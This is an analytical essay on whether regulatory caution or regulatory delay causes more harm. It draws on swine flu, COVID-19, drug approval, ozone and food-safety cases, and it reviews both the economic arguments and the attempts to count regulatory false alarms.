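Hansen and Tickner think it is "not at all obvious" that the decision was wrong, given what scientists knew and how many people might have died. That is a fair judgment of March, when manufacturers needed months to grow the vaccine in eggs and waiting would have meant having no vaccine. But it is too generous about October, when the vaccine was ready and eight months had passed without a confirmed outbreak beyond Fort Dix.

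In their official study of the affair, Richard Neustadt and Harvey Fineberg (1978) criticised officials for treating making the vaccine and using it as a single decision. Sencer was right that stockpiling would have led to more deaths in a real pandemic, because vaccination reached only a fifth of the population in ten weeks. The government could have reduced those additional deaths by vaccinating the elderly and the sick in October and storing the other doses near clinics.

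### The 2009 dispute

Another swine flu virus spread around the world in 2009, and WHO declared a pandemic in June. Governments ordered huge amounts of vaccine. France bought 94 million doses for 65 million people, used about 6 million and cancelled more than half the order. Britain had also spent more than £400 million stockpiling the antiviral drug Tamiflu. When independent reviewers finally obtained the full trial data in 2014, they found that the drug shortened symptoms by less than a day, and they saw no good evidence that it kept people out of hospital.

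In 2010 a committee of the Council of Europe's parliamentary assembly accused WHO of exaggerating the danger, and the *British Medical Journal* revealed that some WHO advisers had taken money from drug companies. WHO commissioned a review under Fineberg, who had helped analyse the 1976 programme. His committee found no evidence that commercial interests had influenced WHO's decisions, though it criticised the organisation for keeping its advisers' names secret. In 2011 the committee also warned that the world was ill prepared for a severe pandemic.

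The pandemic was real, so this was not a false positive. Researchers at the CDC later estimated that it killed between 150,000 and 575,000 people in its first year, most of them under 65, so it took more years of life than an ordinary flu season with as many deaths would. Governments also had to order vaccine in the spring, before anyone knew how deadly the virus was, and often under contracts with no exit clause. But one of the vaccines, Pandemrix, caused narcolepsy in roughly one in 50,000 vaccinated English children, and the rate in Finland was higher. The large orders were an overreaction in hindsight, but placing them was defensible at the time.

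The aftermath of the 2009 pandemic fits the Global Preparedness Monitoring Board's description of panic followed by neglect. The United States handed out about 85 million high-grade masks from its national stockpile during it and had not replaced most of them when COVID-19 arrived.

### Caution that cost lives in 2020 and 2021

Regulators who were trying to be careful caused some of the worst delays of the COVID-19 pandemic, so the pandemic provides evidence for both sides.

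American hospital and university laboratories can normally develop and use their own tests without the FDA's authorisation. The declaration of an emergency in February 2020 triggered rules that required each laboratory to get it first. The only authorised test was the CDC's, and the kits the CDC sent to state laboratories had a faulty component. The FDA relaxed the rule on 29 February. By then South Korea had tested close to 100,000 people, while the United States had tested very few and the virus was spreading undetected in Seattle and New York.

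The FDA argues in its defence that an inaccurate test can be worse than none, and its later experience supports this. In March it let companies sell antibody tests without review. Many poor products entered the market, and in May the agency started demanding evidence again. Still, university laboratories with years of experience were a much smaller risk than unknown importers, and the FDA could have treated them differently from the start.

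In March 2020, researchers proposed testing vaccines through challenge trials, in which young, healthy volunteers are deliberately infected. In an ordinary trial, researchers give a vaccine or a placebo to some 30,000 people and wait for enough of them to catch the disease. A challenge trial needs perhaps 100 people and produces results in weeks. Tens of thousands volunteered, but no regulator allowed a challenge trial until 2021, when a British team gave the virus to 36 people. Half became infected, and none became seriously ill.

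There were reasonable arguments against deliberately infecting volunteers in vaccine trials any sooner. Doctors had no effective treatment if a volunteer became gravely ill, and success in healthy 25-year-olds would not have shown that a vaccine protected people of 80. Regulators would still have wanted safety data from thousands of people. Earlier approval would also have saved far fewer lives than the average of more than a million a month that vaccines saved on Watson's figures, because doses were so scarce at first. Governments have less excuse for not preparing a stock of virus in the spring, which would have cost little and kept the option of such trials open.

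In March 2021 Germany, France, Italy and other European countries suspended the AstraZeneca vaccine after reports of rare blood clots. Most resumed within days, when the European Medicines Agency judged that the benefits outweighed the risks. The danger was real, but it depended heavily on age. Cambridge University's Winton Centre compared harms and benefits per 100,000 people over 16 weeks, at a low level of infection:

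| Age | Intensive-care admissions prevented | Serious clots caused |
|---|---|---|
| 20–29 | 0.8 | 1.1 |
| 60–69 | 14.1 | 0.2 |

Stopping the vaccine was reasonable for people in their twenties where they could have a different one, but it was an overreaction for people in their sixties while infections were rising. Defenders of the pauses reply that regulators lose the public's trust if they ignore a safety signal. That may be true, but polls taken afterwards found that more than half of Germans considered the vaccine unsafe, so the pause did not do much for trust.

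### Readiness and restriction

These episodes make more sense if we separate readiness from restriction. Readiness means having the resources to act, such as laboratories, trained tracers, masks, vaccine designs and spare factory capacity. If the danger never comes, taxpayers have lost a modest sum and hardly anyone is worse off. A lockdown, or an injection for every citizen, burdens everybody at once, and the danger at that moment has to justify it.

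Alexander's 1976 proposal was to prepare, and it would have avoided nearly all the harm the programme did. South Korea had prepared a testing system, and it got through 2020 without a national stay-at-home order. Britain was less prepared and ended up with much heavier restrictions. The pandemic record therefore strongly supports spending money in advance, but gives much weaker support to restricting people early on thin evidence. However, waiting is unusually harmful when infections quadruple in a week, and a government can lift a restriction after a few weeks if the alarm turns out to be false.

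Preparation can also fail. Britain spent heavily on Tamiflu but had almost no capacity for mass testing, because it had prepared for one disease. Stockpiles also expire. Research on dangerous viruses is supposed to help with vaccines, but it could start the next pandemic if a laboratory is careless. Disease surveillance and adaptable vaccine technology are safer purchases than a stockpile of one drug, because they are useful against threats nobody has predicted.

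### Preparedness since COVID-19

Governments have improved some things, but slowly. On 20 May 2025 WHO's members adopted a Pandemic Agreement, which WHO calls legally binding. It is not yet in force, because countries cannot sign it until they finish an annex on sharing pathogens. Under the annex, governments would quickly share samples and genetic sequences of dangerous pathogens and in return get fair access to the resulting vaccines, tests and drugs. Poorer countries want firm guarantees of that access because rich countries bought most of the early COVID-19 vaccines.

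Negotiators missed their first deadline in May 2026. In June, WHO appealed to heads of government in its *Open letter to leaders of G7, G20, BRICS and all nations* (2026). In September, delegates were still discussing which pathogens to cover and which laboratories and databases should take part. Several saw no reason to rush, according to Ramakrishnan's *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations* (2026). Anne-Claire Amprou, France's ambassador for global health, joined the leadership of the talks in November (Cullinan, *Seasoned French Diplomat Returns To Lead Pandemic Annex Talks*, 2026). Members now aim to finish by May 2027 (WHO, *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex*, 2026). At least 60 countries must then ratify the agreement before it takes effect.

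Preparedness is also underfunded. WHO and the World Bank estimated in 2022 that the world needed to spend about $10.5 billion more on it each year. Donors to the Pandemic Fund, which the World Bank set up that year to help poorer countries, had pledged only about $3 billion in total by the end of 2024.

The United States has moved in the opposite direction. It left WHO in January 2026 and will not be part of the agreement. In May 2025 its health department cancelled a contract with Moderna for pandemic flu vaccines, and in August it began winding down 22 other mRNA vaccine projects, worth nearly $500 million. The health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., argued that such vaccines protect poorly against respiratory viruses and that older methods are safer. The mRNA vaccines prevent infection only briefly, but they prevented a great many deaths, and manufacturers can redesign them for a new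 virus faster than any vaccine grown in eggs.

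## General arguments about which error is worse

Advocates chose the five cases, so the cases alone cannot show which error is generally worse. People on every side also make general arguments about who gains from a decision, who loses, and whether anyone can undo a mistake. Each argument rests on assumptions that fit some technologies much better than others.

### Small benefits and large, late harms

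The economist Talbot Page made the classic argument for fearing false negatives in a 1978 article, *A Generic View of Toxic Chemicals and Similar Risks*. He listed traits that such hazards tend to share. Scientists don't understand well how they cause harm. Their benefit is modest, often because a slightly more expensive substitute would do the same job. The possible harm is catastrophic but looks unlikely. Buyers and sellers share the benefit, while the harm falls on people who had no say, appears years later and is hard to reverse.

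If a product has these traits, wrongly banning it costs its users a little money, while wrongly allowing it may harm other people's health. Page compared this with a criminal trial. Courts demand strong proof because they consider convicting an innocent person worse than freeing a guilty one. He argued that regulators who demand similar proof against a chemical adopt the courts' standard without having the courts' reason for it.

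In a later paper, *A Framework for Unreasonable Risk in the Toxic Substances Control Act*, Page also took account of how weak safety tests are. Suppose a laboratory feeds the food preservative from the earlier example to 50 rats. If the preservative causes cancer and gives a rare tumour to 1% of rats, the chance that none of the 50 develops the tumour is 0.99⁵⁰, or about 61%. A clean result therefore lowers the probability that the preservative is dangerous only from 10% to about 6%, which is still above the break-even probability of 4%.

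The best reply is that benefits can also be large, delayed and spread among strangers. Someone who breathes cleaner air because a reactor replaced a coal plant may never have bought the reactor's electricity and will not know what harm it prevented. Page's list fits leaded petrol almost perfectly but fits nuclear power badly, because the benefit of nuclear power was not modest.

### Choices that nobody can undo

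Another argument for caution is that people may learn more later. *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) considers whether to develop a wild area when nobody yet knows how much people will value it. A government that leaves the area alone can still develop it later, but cannot restore it once it has been developed.

Suppose a dam would bring $10 million in its first ten years and $60 million after that. After ten years the wild valley will turn out to be worth either $100 million or $10 million, with equal odds.

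| Choice | Valley proves valuable | Valley proves ordinary | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build now | $70 million | $70 million | $70 million |
| Never build | $100 million | $10 million | $55 million |
| Wait ten years, then decide | $100 million | $60 million | $80 million |

An official who compares only the first two rows will build. Waiting is better, even for a government that is not risk-averse, because the government can then choose to build only if the valley proves ordinary. Traeger (2014), in *On option values in environmental and resource economics*, distinguishes two measures that economists often confuse. Arrow and Fisher's "quasi-option value" is what the learning is worth to a government that has already decided to wait. Here it is $20 million, since a government that waited and learned nothing would still build the dam, which would then be worth $60 million. The other measure,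 the net gain from waiting rather than building now, is only $10 million.

Critics of this argument accept the arithmetic but point out that caution can be irreversible too. The OECD gives the example of equipment that has only one use, such as a fishing fleet, whose owners cannot recover their money if a rule later proves unnecessary. Deaths that occur while a regulator waits are a more serious irreversible loss. The argument also depends on someone learning something in the meantime, and a ban on using a technology can prevent the learning that was supposed to justify the ban.

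The argument fits CFCs well, because they stay in the air for decades and scientists were learning about them quickly in the late 1970s. It doesn't fit India's moratorium on Bt aubergine, which prevented Indian farmers from producing the kind of evidence that Bangladesh had within a few years. In Germany, the argument supports keeping the reactors, because a government can close a working reactor next year but can hardly reopen one after engineers have dismantled it.

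### Repeated chances of ruin

The most uncompromising argument for precaution comes from Taleb, Read and colleagues (2014), in *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)*. Nassim Taleb is a former trader known for his writing on rare, extreme events. The paper is about ruin, meaning a loss from which there is no recovery, like that of a gambler who has lost everything and must leave the table. Someone who takes a small chance of ruin once will probably survive, but someone who keeps taking it almost certainly will not. If each gamble carries a chance p of ruin, the chance of ruin somewhere in n gambles is:

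1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With p at one in 10,000, the figures are:

| Number of gambles | Chance of ruin |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01% |
| 100 | 1% |
| 1,000 | 9.5% |
| 10,000 | 63% |
| 50,000 | 99.3% |

Taleb and colleagues argue that the end of humanity or of the natural world would be an infinite loss because it would last forever. Even a tiny probability of an infinite loss is an infinite expected loss, which no finite benefit can outweigh. They conclude that ordinary cost-benefit analysis does not apply to such risks.

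"The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)" would apply the principle only to harms that can spread through a whole system and have no natural limit on their size. Human weight has such a limit, since nobody weighs ten times the average, but one billionaire can own more than millions of other people together. The paper excludes small amounts of nuclear power because an accident does local damage of a kind that scientists have studied closely. It includes genetically modified crops because they can breed with wild relatives, farmers grow the same few varieties over huge areas, and nearly everyone eats them. Older crops spread slowly enough for harmful variants to die out locally, whereas a company can put a new gene into much of a continent's maize within a few years.

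The decades of safe harvests that some people cite are almost no evidence against a very small yearly risk of disaster. If that risk were one in 10,000, the chance of getting through 30 years unharmed would be 99.7%.

Critics can accept the formula and still reject its use against genetically engineered crops. It requires the same chance of ruin in every gamble. If breeders' growing knowledge halved the chance each time, starting from one in 10,000, the total could never exceed about two in 10,000. More importantly, nobody has shown that the chance is above zero for a Bt gene. Biologists point out that genes also move between species without human help. In 2015 Tina Kyndt and colleagues reported bacterial DNA in every cultivated sweet potato they tested. Taleb and colleagues had already replied to this point, arguing that natural selection had tested such transfers over many generations.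 But growing one variety everywhere is dangerous with or without genetic engineering. In 1970 a fungus destroyed about 15% of the American maize crop because conventional breeders had given most of it the same vulnerable trait. Seed companies then changed their seed, and the harvest recovered.

Treating ruin as an infinite loss also causes a problem for bans. If any chance of ruin outweighs any benefit, the argument would forbid even a ban with a one-in-a-trillion chance of leading to famine, war and collapse. Taleb and colleagues avoid this by treating ordinary risks as practically zero, since life has survived billions of years of natural variation. Whether a modified crop is an ordinary risk is then a question about biology, but they resist leaving it to biologists, whom they compare to carpenters who claim to understand the odds at roulette. But those odds depend partly on whether the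 wheel has a zero, which a carpenter could check, and biologists can similarly check facts about a crop that affect its risk.

Among the five cases, ozone depletion fits the ruin argument best, because CFCs damaged the ozone layer, which protects all life on land. Leaded petrol does not fit, because it did enormous harm but never threatened humanity's survival. A regulator who took precautions only against ruin would have allowed it.

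### Trial, error and wealth

People who think too much caution does more damage than too little often rely on *Searching for Safety* (1988) by the American political scientist Aaron Wildavsky. He distinguished anticipation (predicting and preventing dangers) from resilience (the ability to cope with harm and recover). He argued that anticipation works when officials know which danger is coming and what to do about it, but that they usually don't, so they spend money on the wrong dangers and prevent the small experiments through which people find out what is dangerous. Reason's *When Safety Becomes Dangerous*, a review of the book, quotes his description of anticipation as a strategy "based on a fear of regret".

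Wildavsky wanted societies to build up wealth and knowledge instead, because these help against dangers that nobody has foreseen. In *Richer is Safer* (1980) he observed that Americans had become safer from accidents and disease as they grew richer between 1870 and 1970. He had already defended his view after the accident at Three Mile Island. On 1 April 1979, four days after the accident began, he wrote a letter headed *Trial Without Error* to the journal that had published his article "No Risk Is the Highest Risk of All", saying he did not think the accident had refuted him.

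In 1999 the economists Randall Lutter, John Morrall and Kip Viscusi estimated that every $15 million a regulation costs leads to one death, because it makes people poorer. According to Sunstein, a stricter American limit on arsenic in drinking water would cost over $200 million a year and save between 5 and 112 lives. If the $15 million estimate is right, that cost would cause about 13 deaths a year, so the limit might kill more people than it saved.

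That figure is doubtful. Rich people live longer partly because good health helps people earn more, and the money a water company spends on filters becomes somebody else's income. Christopher Ruhm found in 2000 that American death rates fell slightly when unemployment rose. Much of the safety that Americans gained between 1870 and 1970 came from sewers, clean water and vaccination, which are forms of anticipation, although a poor country would have struggled to pay for them.

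Trial and error is the stronger part of Wildavsky's case, but it works only when errors show up quickly and do limited damage. According to the publisher's summary of his book, he accepted that society should sometimes try to prevent large-scale harm. Taleb and colleagues also praise small experiments whose failures stay small. They and Wildavsky would disagree mainly about how many experiments meet that condition.

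South Korea's preparation for pandemics fits Wildavsky's argument, because the government learned from its small MERS outbreak how to handle a much worse virus. Leaded petrol is the clearest counterexample, because that trial exposed the whole population to lead and half a century passed before anyone acted on the error.

### Drugs that arrived late or never

Regulators' fear of visible victims can also keep good drugs from patients. The classic attempt to measure this harm concerns the American drug law of 1962, which was passed after thalidomide, a sedative, left about 10,000 babies around the world with severe deformities. Until then, a company only had to submit evidence that a drug was safe, and could sell it after 60 days unless the FDA objected. The new law required proof that the drug worked, gave the FDA control over human trials and ended automatic approval.

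Far fewer new drugs appeared afterwards. Grabowski, Vernon and Thomas, in *Estimating the Effects of Regulation on Innovation*, counted new chemical substances that companies introduced in the United States:

| Years | New drugs |
|---|---|
| 1957–1961 | 233 |
| 1962–1966 | 93 |
| 1967–1971 | 76 |

In 1973 the Chicago economist Sam Peltzman published a study that blamed the law for the whole decline. He used data from 1948 to 1962 to model how many new drugs companies introduced as demand grew, and projected the model forward. The gap between the projection and the actual number was his estimate of the law's effect. He then valued the results using what patients had been willing to pay. Seidman, in *The Politics of Policy Analysis*, reports his yearly totals:

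| Effect of the 1962 law | Value per year |
|---|---|
| Less money wasted on ineffective drugs | about $100 million |
| Fewer new drugs and less information about them | −$300 million to −$400 million |
| Less competition, so higher prices | about −$50 million |

The net loss was therefore $250 million to $350 million a year. The gain was small because, by Peltzman's measure, few drugs had been useless even before the law. He admitted that his conclusions about safety were speculative. He thought Americans would probably be better off accepting a higher risk of another thalidomide to get major new drugs sooner.

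The FDA answered that the decline had begun before 1962 and that the number of important new drugs had not fallen. Grabowski and colleagues found little support for the second claim, but they raised a stronger objection, that Peltzman had attributed everything his model could not explain to the law. Drug companies might also have run out of easy discoveries, adopted more expensive tests as science advanced, or become more careful after thalidomide. The economist Stanley Lebergott told a Senate committee that the number of adventurous drugs would have dropped even if nobody at the FDA had been working.

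Comparing Britain with the United States offered a way to separate these causes, because British companies had the same science and had been through the same scare, but did not have to prove that a drug worked until 1971. Research productivity also fell in Britain, but by less than in the United States. Grabowski and colleagues concluded that the American law had roughly doubled the cost of each new drug. This supports Peltzman's general point but not his full estimate.

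In 1973 Senator Gaylord Nelson told Peltzman that he had no case unless he could name one significant drug that Britons could get and Americans could not. Peltzman named two heart drugs, practolol and oxprenolol. A year later an FDA official conceded that some foreign drugs offered improvements over American ones. But American caution about practolol turned out to be justified. Doctors soon discovered that the drug could damage patients' eyes, and its maker withdrew it from general use in the mid-1970s.

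Recent evidence is more favorable to Peltzman. Mulligan (2022), in *Peltzman Revisited*, finds that approving COVID-19 vaccines quickly in 2020 brought enormous net benefits. He also notes that patients waiting for a drug often turn to treatments outside the FDA's control, some of them unsafe, so delay can also expose patients to harm.

Seidman adds the qualification that a preference for identifiable people can produce too little protection as well as too much. Governments will spend almost anything to rescue a trapped miner but comparatively little on making mines safer. The FDA's restrictions on COVID-19 testing in February 2020 fit the argument about officials' incentives, but the case of CFCs does not, because the visible victims of a ban would have been manufacturers and their workers.

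### Rules that nobody repeals

Even a reasonable precaution can become an overreaction if it stays in force after the danger has passed or scientists have learned more. An official who repeals a rule will be blamed for the next accident and get little credit for the money saved. Companies that have already paid to comply may also want to keep the rule because it hinders new competitors.

Econlib's *Two Thalidomide Disasters* reproduces a passage in which Charles Hooper and David Henderson argue that the 1962 drug law would have done little or nothing to prevent the original thalidomide tragedy but has caused deaths for six decades. The FDA was already judging thalidomide's safety and had not approved it. Their full article, published by the Cato Institute in 2024, cites two drug researchers who thought that thalidomide could have been approved even under the new law.

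They are right that requiring proof of effectiveness would not have stopped thalidomide, which worked well as a sedative. But they understate the rest of the law, which controlled human trials and so dealt directly with how thalidomide had reached Americans. Before 1962, companies could hand out untested drugs as "experiments" with almost no supervision. About 20,000 Americans received thalidomide this way, 624 of them reportedly pregnant, and ten babies were born with deformities as a result.

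Weak rules can also last too long. Britain was still relying on its 2011 flu strategy when COVID-19 arrived, and the demand for proof of harm protected leaded petrol for decades. Slow repeal is therefore more an argument for reviewing all policies regularly than against caution. Europe's treatment of gene-edited plants under a 2001 law fits the complaint that cautious rules are slow to be repealed, but the ozone treaty's members have revised it repeatedly.

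### Dangers on every side

Cass Sunstein rejects the strong precautionary principle on the grounds that it gives no guidance, but he does not claim that caution is usually the worse error. If a regulator must act against any plausible risk, however weak the evidence, it must also act against the risks that its own measures create. Ozone near the ground damages people's lungs, but it also blocks some of the ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer, so under the principle officials would have to both reduce it and leave it alone. The stricter limit on arsenic in drinking water raised the same difficulty. The head of the EPA warned that expensive treatment had already led some water companies to close, and that their customers then dug wells with even more arsenic in them.

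Sunstein thinks the precautionary principle seems useful only because people notice some risks and overlook others. They mind losing what they have more than missing a gain, they fear dangers that are easy to picture, and they assume that nature is benign. Governments are selective too. Europe, for instance, has been more cautious than the United States about hormones in beef but less cautious about mad cow disease.

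Taleb and colleagues reply that Sunstein treats all risks alike, when a local loss and the ruin of a whole system call for different rules. They also argue that people can respect nature's long record of survival without believing nature is kind. A simpler reply is that most defenders of precaution do not support the extreme version he attacks. His argument is strongest for nuclear power, since giving it up usually meant burning more coal, and weakest for the ban on CFC spray cans, because the substitutes were cheap and brought little danger of their own.

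John Graham and Jonathan Wiener turned the same observation into a practical method in *Risk versus Risk* (1995). They classified countervailing risks by whether the new harm is of the same type as the old one and whether it falls on the same people:

| | Same people | Different people |
|---|---|---|
| Same type of harm | A factory replaces asbestos with another material that causes cancer | Rich countries buy up a vaccine, and more people die of the disease elsewhere |
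| Different type of harm | Refiners replace lead with benzene, which causes leukaemia | Manufacturers replace CFCs with HFCs, which warm the climate |

Graham and Wiener advised regulators to compare all the risks and look for a measure that reduces several at once, which a ban often fails to do.

Samuel Rascoff and Richard Revesz objected in 2002 that this kind of analysis is biased against regulation, because analysts look for a rule's unintended harms and neglect its unintended benefits. Removing lead from petrol supports their objection, because it also allowed cuts in other exhaust pollutants. Germany's nuclear phase-out is a much better example for Graham and Wiener, because the extra coal smoke seems to have killed more people than the phase-out could plausibly have saved.

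### Proportionate precaution

Several philosophers accept Sunstein's logic but think a careful precautionary principle is still defensible. Daniel Steel requires the principle to be consistent, meaning that a version that recommends a measure must not also forbid it. Suppose a rule requires regulators to block anything that might plausibly kill 20 people. It forbids selling the preservative, which might kill 1,000, but it also forbids the ban, which would lead to 40 deaths from food poisoning. Steel would reject that version. If the threshold is 500 deaths, the rule forbids only the sale and is therefore consistent. He also requires efficiency, so a regulator that could prevent the cancers by limiting the dose should do that rather than ban the preservative.

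Anyone can invent a story in which a new technology ends in catastrophe, so the Swedish philosopher Sven Ove Hansson suggests testing speculative dangers by checking whether an equally believable story leads in the opposite direction. A modified crop might upset an ecosystem, but it might also save a harvest from a new disease, and if neither story has better evidence, they cancel out. The 1974 warning about CFCs would have passed this test, because chemists could describe the reactions that destroy ozone and nobody had a comparable account of CFCs protecting it.

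In 2000 the European Commission advised that precautions should be proportionate to the chosen level of protection and follow an examination of the costs and benefits of acting and of not acting. Sunstein calls this advice generally sensible, but he objects to the Commission's claim that health takes precedence over economic considerations, because a tiny gain in health cannot justify unlimited spending.

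The right level of caution in approving drugs can vary widely between diseases. American regulators normally accept a 2.5% chance of approving a drug that does not work. In *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?*, Leah Isakov, Andrew Lo and Vahid Montazerhodjat compared the harm from approving a useless drug with the harm from rejecting a good one. They found that regulators should accept a 27.9% chance for pancreatic cancer, which kills most patients quickly and for which they assumed no existing treatment. For prostate cancer, which is less deadly, they found that even 2.5% was too high.

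Proportionate precaution fits both the dose limits that American nuclear regulators proposed in 2026 and the ozone treaty, which its members tightened as the evidence improved. It is less helpful for a case like leaded petrol in 1926, when nobody had the data and the companies had little reason to collect it. Steel's threshold and Hansson's test both leave much to the judgement of officials, who may lean consistently towards delay or restriction. If most officials lean the same way, a simple rule that pushes the other way could work better than judging each case on its merits, even though neither error is worse in principle.

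## How often each error happens

Several researchers have tried to count whether regulators err more often towards delay or towards restriction. One team found that hardly any alleged false alarms were really false, while another found that every alarm it examined was false. Their answers differ mainly because they started from different lists of cases.

### Eighty-eight alleged false alarms

For the European Environment Agency's first collection of late lessons, published in 2001, the editors asked industry representatives for examples of regulatory precautions that had proved unnecessary, but received no suitable ones. Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner (2007) looked for such cases in *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health*. They searched the literature for terms such as "over-regulation" and "health scares", and interviewed people from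 universities, industry, campaign groups and think tanks. The agency published an extended account by Hansen and Tickner in 2013.

They found 88 cases that somebody had called a false positive. Most came from four authors or pairs of authors. One of these sources was *A Review of the Greatest Unfounded Health Scares of Recent Times* (1997), by the American Council on Science and Health, an advocacy group that has taken money from industry.

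A case had to meet two conditions to count as a regulatory false positive. First, regulators must have suspected a risk and acted against it, for instance with a ban, a restriction or a warning label. Ordering more research was not enough. Second, later evidence had to show with "high confidence" that the suspected risk did not exist. Hansen and Tickner took this term from the United Nations climate panel's scale, where it means 67–95%. They read reviews by international bodies such as WHO, then reviews by national bodies, then journal articles, and usually rejected a case if the experts disagreed.

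Their table of verdicts adds up as follows:

| Verdict | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Real risk | 28 | Passive smoking and lung cancer |
| Evidence unresolved ("the jury is still out") | 32 | Mobile phones |
| Alarm that led to no regulation | 11 | MMR vaccine and autism |
| Critics looked at only some of the risks ("too narrow a definition of risk") | 7 | Nuclear power |
| Action against one risk could create another | 6 | Nitrites in bacon |
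| False positive | 4 | Saccharin |

These results reflect badly on the people who compile lists of false alarms. Some lists included ozone depletion and the toxic industrial chemicals called PCBs. Eleven of the supposed regulatory mistakes involved no regulation.

### The four that passed

In 1977 the United States began requiring a cancer warning on the sweetener saccharin because it gave rats bladder cancer. Scientists later concluded that the mechanism that causes the cancer in rats does not apply to people, and Congress dropped the warning in 2000. Saccharin stayed on sale throughout. Hansen and Tickner consider the label justified when it was introduced, since nobody could have known then that the rat results were misleading.

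Food irradiation uses gamma rays, X-rays or electron beams to kill bacteria and insects. The FDA allowed it for canned bacon in 1963 and withdrew permission in 1968, after a review found that animals fed irradiated food had fewer surviving offspring. The agency approved no more uses until the 1980s. A WHO review in 1981 found the food safe at the usual doses, and the FDA has since allowed irradiated fruit, poultry and red meat, though many shoppers avoid them. According to the US Department of Agriculture, irradiating 10% of American poultry would save up to $50 million a year.

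The third case is the swine flu vaccination campaign of 1976. The fourth is southern corn leaf blight, the fungal disease that caused the American maize losses of 1970. The Department of Agriculture had farmers plant extra maize in 1971 in case the disease struck again. It returned but did much less damage, probably because the weather was different, so it is hard to argue that the risk did not exist.

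Neither the vaccination campaign nor the extra maize restricted a technology, so only saccharin and food irradiation are examples of what critics of precaution usually complain about.

### What the definition leaves out

Hansen and Tickner conclude that false positives are "few and far between as compared to false negatives". Of 88 complaints by critics, four passed a strict test, or about 5%. Excluding the unresolved cases and those that led to no regulation, the share is four out of 45, or 9%. Neither figure measures the share of precautions that were needless.

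The 32 unresolved cases matter more. If each had an even chance of being harmless, about 16 would be, and the survey would not count any needless restrictions among them. One possible example is the sweetener cyclamate, which the United States banned in 1969 after rats developed bladder tumours. In 1985 a National Academy of Sciences committee concluded that cyclamate did not cause cancer by itself, though it might strengthen the effect of other carcinogens. The American ban is still in force, but Europe allows cyclamate.

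Scientists rarely declare anything harmless. When Hansen and Tickner were writing, the International Agency for Research on Cancer had assessed more than 900 substances and other agents and had put only one in its category "probably not carcinogenic to humans", which it has since abolished. A researcher who counts a false positive only after scientists declare the suspected hazard harmless will therefore find few, however many there are.

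The table has two entries on genetically modified crops, one for modified organisms in general and one for the fear that pollen from Bt maize would kill monarch butterflies. Both are classed as unresolved. That was defensible for the general entry, because it covers ecological effects as well as food safety, and some harms from farming, such as resistant weeds, are real. An entry for food safety alone would probably count as resolved today, since the National Academies' large 2016 review found no substantiated evidence of harm.

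Hansen and Tickner did narrow the question in this way for food irradiation. They judged only the risk to people who eat the food, because they could not rule out risks to workers or from terrorism. If they had treated irradiation as they treated nuclear power, they would have rejected it for too narrow a definition of risk.

They reject nuclear power as a case of overreaction because a reactor accident can release a great deal of radiation, so fear of accidents was not irrational, and because critics of the rules had ignored radioactive waste and the cost of nuclear electricity. They also argue that economic troubles did more than fear to end the building of reactors. A footnote adds that the American halt to construction was only a de facto moratorium, so it could equally count as an alarm that led to no regulation.

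They are right that nuclear power is not a false positive, but testing whether a risk was imaginary doesn't show whether the rules were too strict. High cost is a reason for a utility not to buy a reactor, but it doesn't justify stricter safety rules and may partly result from them. The footnote is only partly fair. No federal law prohibited new reactors, but California has barred them since 1976, pending an approved way to dispose of the waste. A regulator can also stop a technology without banning it, as Europe did with genetically modified crops between 1998 and 2004.

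The National Academies similarly note that Talbot Page's division of substances into carcinogenic and harmless is useful for showing how to balance the two errors, but that actual problems are seldom so clear-cut. In 1990, for example, Perrier recalled its mineral water over traces of benzene. The FDA estimated that someone who drank about half a litre a day for life would face an extra cancer risk of one in a million. Hansen and Tickner list this as a real risk, which is literally true.

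The survey leaves out excessive rules against real dangers, on the grounds that judging what is excessive is highly subjective. That is a reasonable limit, but a survey that leaves out most kinds of over-regulation cannot support the claim that common concerns about over-regulation "are not justified, based on empirical evidence".

The risk analyst Cox (2007), in *Regulatory False Positives*, argued that the original survey also called some risks real on weak grounds. He said its criteria treated deliberately cautious assumptions as facts (for example, that children would swallow soil contaminated with dioxin) and ambiguous statistical associations as proof of cause. He pointed out that such criteria could classify even a nonexistent risk as real. The criteria do seem lopsided, because a false positive required high confidence that the risk was absent, while the published criterion for a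 real risk required only a hazard and people exposed to it. Hansen and Tickner accept that other researchers might sort some cases differently but doubt that this would change the overall result.

Hansen and colleagues concluded from this count that worries about false positives are not a reasonable argument against using the precautionary principle in future. But the 2013 account suggests that false positives may be scarce because regulators try hard to avoid them. Courts can overturn rules, agencies must often justify the cost, and affected companies fight back. If so, the cases come from a system that demanded strong evidence before acting, and they do not show how many false positives there would be if regulators acted on weaker evidence.

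No one made a comparable count of false negatives by collecting 88 alleged cases and testing them against an equally strict definition. The European Environment Agency chose the topics for its 2013 volume with advice from its editors and an advisory board. The part on health hazards has one chapter on false positives and nine on false negatives, including one on leaded petrol. Those nine chapters show that serious delays happened, but without a comparable count they cannot show that false negatives are more common than false positives.

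### Warnings that made the news

In *True Warnings and False Alarms*, the sociologist Mazur (2004) studied warnings rather than complaints about regulation. His sample was 31 American controversies from 1948 to 1971, collected by an earlier researcher, Edward Lawless. They included asbestos, thalidomide and the food additive MSG, according to Resources for the Future's *Does the Media Raise False Alarms About Technological Risks?*. Using three decades of later evidence, Mazur judged 18 of the warnings true and 13 false.

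That makes 42% of the warnings false, far higher than Hansen and Tickner's 5%. But Mazur asked only whether each warning was true, and some false warnings led to no regulation. The sample is also so small that the true share could be anywhere from about 25% to 60%, even if Lawless had picked the cases at random. He did not, since he listed only cases that had become public controversies. The publisher of Mazur's book quotes a reviewer who observed that nobody had made a comparable study of warnings that went unheeded and later proved true.

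Experts can also disagree about the same case. Hansen and Tickner cite Mazur as the source for treating MSG and mercury in fish as false alarms, but themselves classify both as real risks. Mercury in fish can harm an unborn child's brain. The evidence that MSG is harmful is much weaker, and American regulators consider it safe.

Mazur also looked for signs that could have distinguished true warnings from false ones at the time. True warnings more often came from ordinary research at a recognised scientific institution than from a government official or a campaign group. They also tended to appear when few other health scares were in the news. The amount of publicity made no difference. *True Warnings and False Alarms*, a review of the book in the magazine *Resources*, notes that the warning about the insecticide DDT had neither sign of a true warning. Rachel Carson, who made it famous, was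 writing as a journalist and citizen, and there had recently been alarms about thalidomide and weedkiller on cranberries.

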